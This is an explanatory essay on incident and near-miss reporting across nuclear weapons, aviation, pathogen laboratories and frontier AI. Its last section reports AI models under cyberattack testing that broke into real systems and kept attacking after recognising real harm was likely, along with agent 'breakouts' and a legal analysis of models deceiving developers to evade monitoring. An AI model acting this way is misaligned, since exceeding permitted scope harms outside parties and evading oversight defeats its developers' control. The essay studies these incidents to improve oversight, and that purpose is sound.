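Three days later, air defence headquarters received word that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Officers learned only after no explosion came that a radar operator had inserted a test tape simulating an attack, Connor reports in *Military \`bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*. In November 1979, a training scenario again got into the live warning system.

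Some precautions created dangers of their own. In January 1968 a bomber with four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland. It was there partly to watch over an early-warning radar, so that commanders would know whether the Soviet Union had destroyed the base. If the aircraft had hit the base and cut its communications, commanders could have mistaken the crash for a Soviet attack. The armed forces could learn quickly, at least after an accident too public to ignore. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, notes that the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air the day after the crash.

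The US military learned less from events it could conceal. During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them without authorisation from Washington. According to Connor, Sagan found that someone altered the evidence before investigators could discover the rigging. Sagan blamed such failures partly on "the politics of blame", a phrase ESReDA quotes. A disciplined organisation can punish mistakes severely, which gives its members a strong reason to hide them.

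Even honest records of a close call can support opposite conclusions. Officers can treat a false alarm that someone caught in time as proof that the checks work, or as a sign that they were lucky and will eventually miss one. Sagan called this the "catch 22 of close calls", as the Hudson Institute notes in a study of nuclear forces.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. Defenders of the other view can reply that none of these events led to an accidental nuclear explosion or war. But by the 3/*n* rule, 80 years without an accidental nuclear war are compatible with a risk of nearly 4% a year. Sagan's cases cannot show whether a catastrophe was inevitable, because nobody knows how often the safeguards would have held. They are stronger evidence that an organisation may hide or misunderstand its near misses even when it has every reason to learn from them.

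### How research differs from routine operation

Four features of research might prevent it from learning as airlines did.

A pilot can tell that a plane is 500 feet too low because a chart gives the right height, but researchers often do something for the first time and have no such reference. Barkett and colleagues observe that NASA had mature procedures when it came to accept more risk, and that Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737. AI developers, they write, have no mature standard, so whatever the industry does becomes the norm. An engineer who sees a model do something odd may therefore have no way to tell whether it is a warning.

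A written prediction can largely replace an established routine as the standard for recognising deviations. The shuttle's first damaged O-ring was a clear deviation because the designers had expected no damage. A research team can record beforehand what it expects and what would make it stop, and require someone outside the team to approve any change to either. This works well for limits that the team sets itself, such as keeping an AI agent inside its test environment. It helps less with behaviour that nobody thought to predict.

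High-consequence research has far fewer repetitions to learn from than airlines, which make the same kinds of flight millions of times. After thirty experiments without an accident, the 95% upper bound on the risk of an accident in each experiment is still nearly 10%, and the next experiment may involve a different virus or a more capable AI model.

The tasks around an experiment repeat much more often than the experiment does. Many laboratories use the same gloves, air filters and freezers, and could pool their records of failures. AI developers can deliberately run the same containment test thousands of times. But those runs are evidence about the model tested, and a later model may escape containment that held the earlier one. Barkett and colleagues therefore want new safety evidence for each more capable generation of models.

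**Competition for priority.** The scientist who publishes second gets little credit, and AI companies fear that a rival will overtake them. Barkett and colleagues argue that people who urge caution in AI companies now have to prove that a release is dangerous, just as engineers had to prove that launching *Challenger* was dangerous the night before it flew. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a mathematical model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging rivals to deploy immature systems sooner.

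Airlines and aircraft makers also compete hard, yet they have become safer. A rule that applies to every rival removes much of the advantage of skipping a precaution, and writing an incident report takes far less time than delaying a release. But national rules do not bind foreign competitors, who may be the ones a company fears most.

Barkett and colleagues suggest testing how much competition is eroding caution at AI companies by checking whether the companies revise their safety policies after new evidence about risk or after a rival's product launch. If companies repeatedly loosened their policies after such launches, that would suggest they were yielding to pressure. The researchers have not yet done this study, and they concede that the present evidence is also consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions.

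Some incident reports are dangerous to publish. The details of a misleading aviation chart help nobody to cause a crash, but a candid report on an experiment that unexpectedly made a virus more contagious could show others how to repeat it. Removing the researchers' names would not reduce that risk. A report on how an AI agent escaped might reveal security flaws that other companies have not fixed. Trust is hard to establish when sharing information carries such risks. Hatz describes Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, which found that sharing the more complex technologies required close cooperation and a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

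Most lessons do not depend on the dangerous details. A laboratory can report that a brand of glove tears at the cuff without naming the virus, much as regulators can tell residents about a chemical plant without describing its weak points. Software companies commonly warn whoever can fix a flaw and publish the details later. This approach is less useful in biology, where no update can make a dangerous method stop working. US law already restricts disclosure of some information about laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens.

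Secrecy also harms the organisation itself. According to a chapter in a National Academies volume on intelligence work, specialisation already makes it hard for one part of an organisation to understand another, and official secrecy makes it harder. Sharing sensitive reports with a small group of outside experts is therefore safer than restricting them to the team that had the incident.

### Finding dangers before an accident

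Engineers who build a new kind of plant also lack experience of it, so they use methods that do not depend on past accidents.

American law requires chemical plants to carry out a *hazard analysis*, in which engineers often go pipe by pipe and ask what would happen with no flow, too much flow or reverse flow. They also have to consider how parts that work as intended could cause an accident. Dulac and colleagues cite the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs and software both worked as specified. It crashed after the software mistook vibration from the unfolding legs for a landing and switched off the engines.

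*Staged scale-up* means starting small and increasing the size or the danger in steps. A tank ten times as wide, deep and tall as a laboratory vessel holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has only 100 times the wall area. Each litre therefore has a tenth as much wall to lose heat through, and a reaction that stays cool in the laboratory may overheat in the tank. Companies build pilot plants of intermediate size to find such problems. Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar approach for releasing AI models. Developers would need positive evidence of safety before each step, and the people who can halt a release would not answer to those who want to ship it.

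*Containment* limits the damage from failures that the analysis missed. Dulac and colleagues compare it to lifeboats, which are useful whatever sinks the ship. The containment building at Three Mile Island kept most of the radioactive material inside, although its designers had not foreseen how the core would melt. Research is harder to contain when an infected worker can carry a pathogen out of the lab, or when an AI model needs a network connection for its task.

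### A safety case for a virus experiment

Operators combine these methods in a *safety case*, in which they must argue, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Britain has required one for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, following the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. The regulator can challenge the argument and refuse to let work begin.

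Suppose a laboratory wants to hold 200 sessions a year with a new strain of an airborne virus. It must show that the chance of a worker carrying the virus home is below 1 in 1,000 a year. It has records of 2,000 sessions with related strains in the same rooms.

| Step in the argument | Evidence from tests | Evidence from incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| The virus stays inside the work cabinet | Smoke shows that air flows inwards | The airflow alarm sounded in 4 of 2,000 sessions |
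| If it escapes, a respirator protects the worker | Every worker passes a fit test | Workers found a loose or damaged respirator in 20 of 2,000 sessions |
| If the worker catches it, the laboratory isolates them in time | Staff responded correctly in 18 of 20 drills | Past exposures show how long workers took to report them |

The laboratory assumes that every alarm means a release and that every faulty respirator leads to an infection. The expected number of workers who take the virus home each year is then

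200 × 4/2,000 × 20/2,000 × 2/20 = 0.0004,

or about 1 in 2,500 years. The case seems to succeed.

A reviewer then reads the four alarm reports in full. In one, the worker had loosened the respirator to shout to a colleague over the alarm. Respirators may therefore be much more likely to fail during an alarm than at other times. If the true chance of failure during an alarm is 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 100, the expected rate rises to once in 100 years, ten times the limit. A single event is poor evidence for the exact chance, but it is enough to undermine the original argument. The laboratory could give workers radios, train them to leave before talking and test the new routine in drills.

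Incident reports remain useful after the work starts. If alarms become more frequent than 1 in 500 sessions, for instance, the laboratory should stop and revise the case. But past reports cannot show whether people with the new strain become infectious before they feel ill, which would make isolation much less reliable. The laboratory would have to begin with a weakened strain, or isolate everyone in the room after each alarm until it knew more.

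A safety case can also become a way to justify a decision people have already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. The official inquiry found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had been flying for more than 30 years.

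## Incident reporting and oversight in pathogen laboratories

The safety case for the virus experiment relied on records of alarms, faulty respirators and past exposures. Real laboratories often keep such records but seldom share them, so a laboratory planning similar work can rarely learn from others. Governments require reports of some accidents, mostly those in which a pathogen may have reached a worker.

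### Containment levels and laboratory infections

Laboratories operate at one of four biosafety levels, which combine equipment, building design and working practices. As GAO describes them, level 1 suits microbes not known to make healthy adults ill, and level 2 suits those that pose a moderate risk. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease if inhaled, and level 4 is for dangerous and exotic microbes that pose a high risk of life-threatening disease. From level 2 upwards, much of the riskier work takes place in a safety cabinet, which draws air away from the worker and through a filter. Many countries also sort pathogens into four risk groups, which roughly match the levels.

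A *laboratory-acquired infection* is an infection caught through laboratory work. An *exposure* is contact that could have caused an infection, such as a needle through a glove. Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026), in *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, studied 1,058 people exposed in Canadian laboratories from 2016 to 2024 and found that 96.6% did not become infected. Laboratories therefore have far more near misses to learn from than infections.

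### Accidents that shaped the debate

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible, but outsiders did not establish the source until 1994, when Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Few people now doubt that the anthrax came from there. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, gave a second-hand account in which a worker removed a clogged air filter and left a note, but nobody copied it into the logbook, and the next shift started the machinery without a filter.

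After the 2003 SARS epidemic ended, the virus infected laboratory workers in three places. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) gives the numbers. In Singapore, a student caught SARS in August 2003 from a contaminated sample of another virus. In Taiwan, a researcher caught it that December while cleaning up a spill, and by one account stayed at home for days for fear of disgracing his institute. Neither infected anyone else. The third accident, in Beijing in April 2004, exposed 747 people and led to 11 cases. A student who worked at the Beijing institute infected her mother, who died. Investigators suspected that staff had handled live virus they believed they had killed.

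Three lapses at US government laboratories came to light in the summer of 2014. At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, staff sent anthrax bacteria to laboratories with weaker safeguards after a treatment that had not reliably killed them. Dozens of people may have been exposed, but none fell ill. Another CDC laboratory had shipped a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1, a dangerous bird flu. The laboratory that received it reported the contamination in May, but CDC's leaders did not hear of it for about six weeks. Workers clearing a cold room at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s.

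CDC's anthrax mistake was front-page news, but the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah kept shipping anthrax that it wrongly believed was dead until a customer found live bacteria in May 2015. Unlike the crew of TWA flight 514, Dugway had almost certainly seen the warning, but nobody required it to recheck its own method.

Many virologists think Covid-19 spread from animals at a market in Wuhan, while some scientists and intelligence agencies favour a laboratory accident. In June 2025 an expert group convened by the World Health Organization found that the available evidence pointed to an animal origin. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the data it requested. Complete incident and staff health records from Wuhan's laboratories might have settled the question, so good records can also protect a laboratory that has done nothing wrong.

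### What laboratories must report

Four countries' rules show how much the duty to report varies.

| Rules | What laboratories must report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Select Agent Program | Any theft, loss or release of a listed pathogen or toxin | CDC or the Department of Agriculture |
| US NIH Guidelines | Significant accidents, illnesses and violations in research with engineered genetic material, at institutions that NIH funds for such work | NIH |
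| Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act | Exposures to any pathogen in risk group 2 or above | Public Health Agency of Canada |
| Britain's injury and dangerous occurrence regulations | Work-related infections, and incidents that released or could have released a pathogen likely to cause severe illness | Mainly the Health and Safety Executive |
| Singapore's Biological Agents and Toxins Act | Infections, adverse events and incidents involving certain pathogens and toxins | Ministry of Health |

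The British rule covers some near misses because it includes the words "could have released". The other rules mainly cover actual releases and exposures.

The US select agent list contains pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat, such as anthrax and Ebola. It leaves out the microbes that cause AIDS, tuberculosis and typhoid, so the select agent programme covered only a fraction of American laboratories, according to a 2010 GAO calculation. Employers at other laboratories must record work-related illnesses under general labour law, but Blacksell, Summermatter and colleagues (2023) point out in *Investment in biosafety and biosecurity* that these illnesses are not necessarily investigated.

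Laboratories registered to work with select agents are inspected often. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's report for 2024, inspectors made 196 visits that year, and 230 organisations were registered at the end of it. OSHA inspected chemical plants far less often in the years before the Texas City explosion. The programme also reports that no worker in a regulated laboratory has died from work with select agents since 2003.

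That record depends partly on what the list includes. Blacksell and colleagues found eight deaths worldwide from laboratory infections between 2000 and 2021. Five were due to *Neisseria meningitidis*, salmonella or the agent of mad cow disease, none of which is on the US list. They attribute two of the others to plague bacteria in the United States. At least one of these, the 2009 death of a Chicago geneticist, involved a weakened strain that the rules exempt. An undiagnosed condition made the strain dangerous to him.

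The public sees much less than the regulators. The select agent programme has published annual totals only since June 2016, and they do not name laboratories. CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016) presented the totals as a way to improve public understanding. Canada publishes a yearly analysis of causes, broken down by type of laboratory. In Britain, *The Guardian* revealed in 2014 more than 100 safety breaches at laboratories, after obtaining reports from the regulator.

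### The latest counts

In 2024 the US programme received 273 reports of releases and nine of losses. It counts any exposure of a worker as a release. Nobody fell ill, and no pathogen spread outside a laboratory. Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping errors, such as failing to update the inventory after using or destroying a vial.

Research accidents account for a minority of these releases. Unregistered laboratories, such as those in hospitals, submitted 190 of the 273 reports, and 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment worked in them. Typically, a technician examines a patient's sample on an open bench and learns only later that it contained a select agent.

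Canada's system, which began in December 2015, covers more than 1,000 licensed facilities and a much wider range of pathogens. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposure incidents affecting 132 people, with one confirmed infection and two suspected ones. For 2023, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 63 incidents affecting 85 people.

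Reported incidents have risen in both countries. The US programme received 83 reports of theft, loss or release in the nearly four years from February 2003. It recorded 199 incidents with possible exposure in 2015 alone, according to SEJ's *First Ever Biosafety Report Details 199 Mishaps With Toxic Agents*, and 219 releases in 2019, according to figures published by the campaign group Judicial Watch. The number of registered organisations has mostly fallen since 2015. The rise probably occurred because more people, including many in hospitals, learned that they had to report, since nothing else suggests that registered laboratories became much more dangerous.

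Canada's rise is harder to interpret. Its rate fell to a low of 37 exposure incidents per 1,000 licences in 2022, then rose to 61.5 in 2023 and 67.5 in 2024, according to *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*. Tran and colleagues suggest that the return to normal work after the pandemic contributed, as did training that made laboratories more familiar with the reporting process. The median delay between incident and report also fell to five days, the shortest since 2020.

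The rate of reported exposures in 2024 was 1.8 times the rate in 2022. Better reporting alone could explain this increase only if laboratories reported at most 55% of exposures in 2022, even assuming they reported every one in 2024. That is possible, but the total number of reports of all kinds fell from 207 in 2023 to 185 in 2024, which does not suggest that laboratories generally became more willing to report. The numbers are also small, and the 2024 rate did not differ significantly from the average for 2016 to 2023.

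The causes of incidents are more useful than the totals. In Canada, people were often exposed when they worked on an open bench with cultures that contained a more dangerous microbe than they realized. In one official US breakdown quoted by Judicial Watch, 138 of 193 releases likewise involved work outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment. The two countries have different rules but share this hazard, which a laboratory can reduce by opening unidentified cultures in a cabinet.

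### Accidents missing from the records

Published accounts miss most laboratory infections. Blacksell and colleagues searched journals, databases and news reports and found 309 infections worldwide from 2000 to 2021, only three of them in Canada. Figures from Canada's reporting system imply that about 36 people were infected there between 2016 and 2024.

The geographic distribution of infections in the review partly reflects who publishes. North America accounts for 79% of the infections, and half of the worldwide total were cases of a common salmonella, most of them from one outbreak among American students and laboratory staff. Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69% of infections to procedural errors, but this category ranges from poor handwashing to choosing the wrong protective equipment. They also warn that severe cases may be more likely to be published.

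They also found 16 escapes, 12 of which reached the outside environment. By far the largest came from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, in 2019. The plant had used expired disinfectant, and 10,528 people became infected with *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a long, feverish illness. A reporting system limited to research laboratories would not have covered this accident.

Surveys of workers also find unreported accidents. *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* compared questionnaire answers from staff at a Brazilian institute with official records and found that 13 of 29 accidents had not been reported. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* reports that a Belgian survey covering 2007 to 2012 uncovered many previously unknown events, and that its results imply roughly 1,000 possible accidents a year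 in Belgium.

### What biosafety officers say

Biosafety officers oversee safety at laboratories that handle pathogens. For *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices*, Manheim asked members of their main professional mailing list what happens to accident reports. Of the 60 respondents, 97% oversaw laboratories that must report exposure to at least some pathogens, but 63% said the reports do not usually leave the institution. Even among the 41 responsible for a biosafety level 3 laboratory, only 14 said they sent reports to a national agency.

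Information about near misses is shared even less. Reporting near misses was an internal policy or simply good practice for 82% of the officers, and a legal duty for only two. One officer guessed that staff at their institution reported far fewer than 5% of near misses, but perhaps more than 95% of incidents involving the most dangerous pathogens.

The officers thought most workers understood that reporting protects their own health, but 82% said something discourages workers from reporting. Of these 49 officers, 59% mentioned loss of funding, and about half mentioned job loss, the effort of reporting, and social pressure.

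The survey is a weak basis for precise percentages. Manheim puts the response rate at about 8.7%, and nine in ten respondents who gave a location were in the United States. Nobody reported running a level 4 laboratory, but the two officers with the largest level 3 laboratories skipped that question while answering the others, which Manheim suspects was deliberate. The officers were also describing other people's motives. Officers at the most lax laboratories were probably the least likely to answer, so the true situation may be worse than the survey suggests.

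Interviews with workers support the officers' account. *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (2025) draws on interviews with 15 people from level 2 laboratories, recruited through the researcher's contacts. Only two worked where managers encouraged reporting. Twelve others said that people reported only serious incidents, after weighing whether reporting was worth the trouble.

Embarrassment can keep laboratory workers from reporting an exposure, even when their own medical care depends on it. In one case, a needle scratched through the glove of a worker handling dengue virus, who found no mark on the skin and told nobody, although the rules required a report. In another, vials of HIV burst and splashed into the eyes of a worker without goggles. The worker feared a scolding and hesitated to tell even the supervisor until a colleague insisted.

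Reporting habits can change. One supervisor said the team took two or three years to stop seeing reports as something negative, and now files them without being asked. An air traffic controller recalled that in the early 1990s colleagues kept quiet about serious events for 30 days, until the radar tapes were recycled. If aviation started with such reluctance, the reluctance of laboratory workers does not prove that reporting cannot work for them.

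### GAO's design and what became of it

GAO based its 2010 design for a laboratory incident reporting system on NASA's system for pilots, the nuclear industry's exchange of operating experience through INPO, and the reporting programmes of veterans' hospitals. It concluded that an industry new to reporting should begin with a low threshold, because nobody yet knows which events matter. Reporting should be voluntary and open to every worker. Workers should be able to describe events in their own words, on paper or online, to somebody inside or outside their institution. The system would need strong confidentiality, a central body to share lessons, and local staff to act on them.

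GAO also recommended three changes to existing select agent reporting: collecting reports of less serious events, offering limited immunity to those who report, and making better use of the data across the field. The Department of Agriculture agreed with all three. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CDC, rejected two and partly accepted the third.

Bills to create a national reporting system were already before Congress when GAO reported, but they never became law. After the 2014 lapses, a federal panel called for a voluntary, non-punitive system. In 2016 the government's biosecurity advisers recommended a database of incidents and near misses, partly because Ritterson and Casagrande had urged it, but the White House guidance of January 2017 omitted the database. The select agent programme began publishing annual reports, but the one for 2024 lists typical causes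 of releases without giving the number of releases from each, so a laboratory manager can learn little from it.

The US government runs two confidential lines for concerns about select agents, which together have received no more than five reports in any year since 2015. The inspectors general of the health and agriculture departments operate them, and the health department's inspector general can also seek fines against laboratories. The FAA's failed reporting programme of 1975 had the same flaw, in that reports went to a body that could also impose penalties. The lines may be useful to a whistleblower who wants a laboratory punished, but they are poorly suited to a technician who has made a mistake.

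GAO's preference for voluntary reports and Canada's compulsory system are compatible. A legal duty works best for events that leave evidence, such as an infection or a course of antibiotics. Near misses are easy to hide, so reporting them depends largely on workers' goodwill. Canada's experience fits this, as it still collects few reports of near misses such as narrowly avoided needlesticks. Of its 185 reports in 2024, 67 concerned incidents without exposure, and in earlier years most reports of that kind were about laboratories that inadvertently possessed or produced a pathogen.

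### The missing data on human error

Ritterson and Casagrande also wanted the database because their firm's assessment of gain-of-function research had found that human error contributed most of the risk. Spills and needle injuries usually start with a slip of the hand, and people fail more often than machines. In the firm's scenarios for an airborne release, someone was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the exhaust fan was to fail.

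Yet the firm could find only one set of human error measurements taken directly from biological laboratories, so it borrowed error rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power. Earlier risk assessments of proposed laboratories had measured equipment failures in detail but either left out human error or assumed one rate for every kind of mistake.

Incident reports alone cannot fill this gap, because calculating an error rate requires the number of successful attempts as well as the number of failures. Canada recorded 17 occurrences involving needles, broken glass and other sharp objects in 2024. If workers handled sharp objects 17,000 times that year, the rate was one in 1,000, but if they handled them 17 million times, it was one in a million. Ritterson and Casagrande therefore proposed laboratory studies of how often people make particular mistakes, alongside the database.

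They suggested starting with $5 million a year, about a thousandth of the budget of the NIH institute that funds most infectious disease research. In return, regulators could set biosafety levels by the risk of an experiment instead of the type of organism, which might mean fewer precautions than now for a routine test on a dangerous microbe and more for an unusual experiment on a milder one.

Canada's classification has a related weakness, because its "human factors" category, cited as a cause in 62% of incidents, covers both accidental slips and deliberate shortcuts. Both a just culture and the choice of remedy depend on telling the two apart. A better tool may prevent a slip, but a shortcut that everybody takes usually means the procedure is too slow or nobody believes in it.

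### Secrecy and the fear of losing funds

Congress tightened the select agent rules in 2002, after letters containing anthrax killed five people. The law bars federal agencies from disclosing laboratories' notifications of thefts, losses and releases in response to freedom of information requests. It also protects records that would reveal which laboratory holds which pathogen. These restrictions sensibly aim to keep thieves and terrorists from finding the material, but the ban on disclosing notifications also covers accidents such as a worker puncturing a glove.

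The ban does not bind state universities, which must follow their own states' public records laws. In 2007 a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, used Texas law to discover that Texas A&M University had failed to report a worker's *Brucella* infection the year before. CDC stopped the university's select agent research, and the university later paid a $1 million penalty. Without outsiders, the infection might never have become public. Although the offence was failing to report the infection, the case also showed other universities how much an accident could harm them once it became public.

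Ritterson and Casagrande found that many institutions were reluctant to share information after *USA Today* ran a series on laboratory accidents. Some also feared that thorough reporting would make them look unsafe compared with less honest institutions, since there was no agreed definition of a reportable incident. Ritterson and Casagrande propose identifying the disincentives that matter most, removing those first, and letting biologists write the definition. One of Manheim's respondents suggested punishing those who fail to report incidents, but not those who report them.

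Canada's government has published accident data every year since 2017 without naming laboratories, and research there has continued, which offers a practical answer to the fear of publicity. Manheim argues that this kind of openness would build trust based on facts, and Colorado State University's *Reporting all biosafety errors could improve labs worldwide* (2021) makes a similar case. Neither has measured public trust before and after disclosure, so the benefit remains a reasonable guess.

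Removing names from reports also works less well for the most dangerous research. An unnamed airport in a NASA report could be any of hundreds, but only eight organisations registered with the US programme have approval for level 4 work. Colleagues could probably identify the laboratory in a report about a level 4 Ebola sample. For such cases, a closed exchange among the laboratories, like the nuclear industry's, may be more realistic than a public database.

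Confidentiality cannot remove every fear about money. A regulator can promise not to fine a laboratory for an honest report, but the scientist may be more worried that the panel deciding on the next grant will hear about the accident from colleagues. NIH both receives accident reports and awards grants, so it could offer more reassurance than most regulators, but scientists may be wary of reporting to it for the same reason.

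### American policy since May 2025

The United States has no single law on laboratory safety. *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Kuiken, 2024), a report for Congress, describes a mixture of guidelines, funding conditions and the select agent rules. One option Kuiken gave Congress was to wait to see how agencies carried out a new federal policy on risky pathogen research, due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

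On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy took effect, President Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime and ended it for such work in China and other countries that the administration considered to have inadequate oversight. It also called for a plan to govern research without federal funding, which American rules largely did not cover. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

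To increase transparency, the order would require institutions with federal funding to report dangerous gain-of-function projects, and the public would be able to see a list of them. The list would show which experiments are under way but not what goes wrong in them, and the order did not include a system for reporting near misses.

Its penalties could even discourage candour, because an institution that breaks the terms can lose its federal funding for life sciences for up to five years. The penalty applies to forbidden research, not accidents, but the two can overlap. If a routine experiment unexpectedly makes a virus more contagious, other laboratories urgently need to know, yet the scientist who reports it may have to prove that the result was a surprise, with the whole university's grants at risk. A safe harbour for prompt reports of unexpected results would reduce this deterrent to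 reporting.

Some reformers want to take oversight away from the agencies that fund or conduct the research. Britain made a similar change after foot-and-mouth virus escaped through leaking drains at the Pirbright research site in 2007 and infected nearby farms. The agriculture department had licensed and inspected the laboratory and was also one of its main customers. The Health and Safety Executive then took over inspection.

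In the United States, the Risky Research Review Act, which Senator Rand Paul introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would create an independent board that must approve high-risk research on pathogens before federal agencies can fund it. David Gillum and other biosafety specialists have proposed a national biosafety and biosecurity agency that would bring the scattered rules together. Supporters argue that CDC and NIH cannot judge their own laboratories and grants impartially. Opponents of a new board fear that it would delay useful work on vaccines and treatments, and that too few people have the expertise to staff it.

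A board that approves experiments would be a regulator and might have to judge its own approval after an accident, so it would not replace an independent investigator. American laboratories still lack such an investigator. After the 2014 anthrax lapse at CDC, for example, the agency itself wrote the main public report, although inspectors from the Department of Agriculture also examined the laboratories involved.

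A registry of biological incidents involving AI would need to record AI's role, which existing categories do not identify separately. If a scientist spilled a culture while following a faulty protocol written by an AI model, Canada's system would probably record the cause as a problem with procedures, and nobody could later find the case by searching for AI as a cause. Adding a question about AI to existing accident forms would be cheaper than building a separate registry, but it would miss incidents outside licensed laboratories, such as a model giving dangerous instructions to somebody working at home.

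## What AI developers must report, and what goes unreported

Canadian laboratories must tell the government when a worker comes into contact with a dangerous pathogen, even if the worker stays well. But the laws on frontier AI, with few exceptions, require a report only after a death, an injury or some other serious harm. The AI incidents of 2026 therefore mostly became public in other ways.

### Harm before release

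Developers now train and test AI models as agents that can browse websites and run programs for hours, and these agents can harm outsiders during training or testing. But much of the work on AI incidents assumes that a model becomes dangerous once customers can use it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, for example, discusses monitoring only for systems already in use.

Experimental models often have fewer restraints than released ones. To find out whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, a company has to let it try without the safeguards that customers would get. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into real systems during tests of this kind. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

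The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one model uploaded malicious code to a public software library, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. The same partner had built all the tests involved.

One clear lesson was to check the connection, and Anthropic's follow-up study in September found a second problem. Researchers edited the record of an incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Anthropic found that the model acknowledged real harm had become more likely but attacked anyway. The open connection let the model reach a real target, but it does not explain why the model would continue once it had reason to think the target was real.

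Anthropic also reported that the models never strayed from the exercises they had been set, never tried to hide what they had done and sometimes tried to stop. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it published the edited record so that others could examine it.

### Databases built from news reports

Volunteers and researchers began collecting AI incidents before governments did. The best-known collection, the AI Incident Database, accepts events in which an AI system harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment, but most of its material comes from press reports, and journalists seldom hear about near misses. In 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a monitor that searches the news automatically. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm.

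Such a database could have recorded the crash of TWA flight 514 in 1974, but not the United crew's narrow escape six weeks earlier. Similarly, a journalist can find a fraud victim or a faked video, but not an AI agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment.

Wei and Heim add that entries often lack the information needed to learn from an event. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from campaign groups and other non-profits, which cannot see a developer's records. Eight of the nine industries Wei and Heim reviewed have reporting systems besides independent databases. The American directory of dam incidents, for instance, draws on government programmes and the engineers who work on dams. AI has no widely used system for reporting near misses.

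### What four laws require

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents.

| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Near misses | Testing and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier AI developers | "Critical safety incidents", mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Only some cases in which a model deceives its developer | Yes, if the event meets the definition |
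| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier AI developers | Same as California | 72 hours | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Frontier AI developers | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | Essentially the same as California | Essentially the same as California |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incidents", meaning serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | No | Unclear for unreleased models |

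Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model, and the model breaks into a shipping company's computers, reads some files and stops. The shipping company loses no money and nobody is hurt.

California's definition has four parts, and the first three describe events that have not happened. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, if someone is hurt as a result. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The third is loss of control that causes death or injury.

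The fourth part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Because it does not require harm, it is the only part of the law that could cover near misses. But it would apply here only if the model had deceived its developer about the break-in, and even then the developer could argue that catastrophic risk had not increased. The developer therefore probably does not have to report the break-in.

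An event that falls outside the definition would not have to be reported in New York or Illinois either, even though their deadlines are shorter. An earlier version of New York's law tied reporting to critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

The break-in caused none of the harms listed in the EU Act, unless the files contained personal data and reading them breached someone's fundamental rights. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that it is not binding. The Act also exempts research and testing on models before release, so the developer could argue that the Act does not apply at all.

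California would probably require a report if the same model, through the same failure, had entered a hospital's computers instead and a patient had been injured because doctors could not open a record. These laws therefore do not require reports of events that differ from a reportable accident only by luck, which are the ones a near-miss system should collect.

Lawmakers had some reason to set a high threshold for reporting, because companies and courts can usually agree on whether someone was injured but are more likely to dispute whether an event "could have caused harm". But the threshold is so high that few incidents have qualified. Fischer and Presta found that no AI breakout had clearly met the states' definition by the end of November 2026. According to GovAI, California officials said that even the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not qualify.

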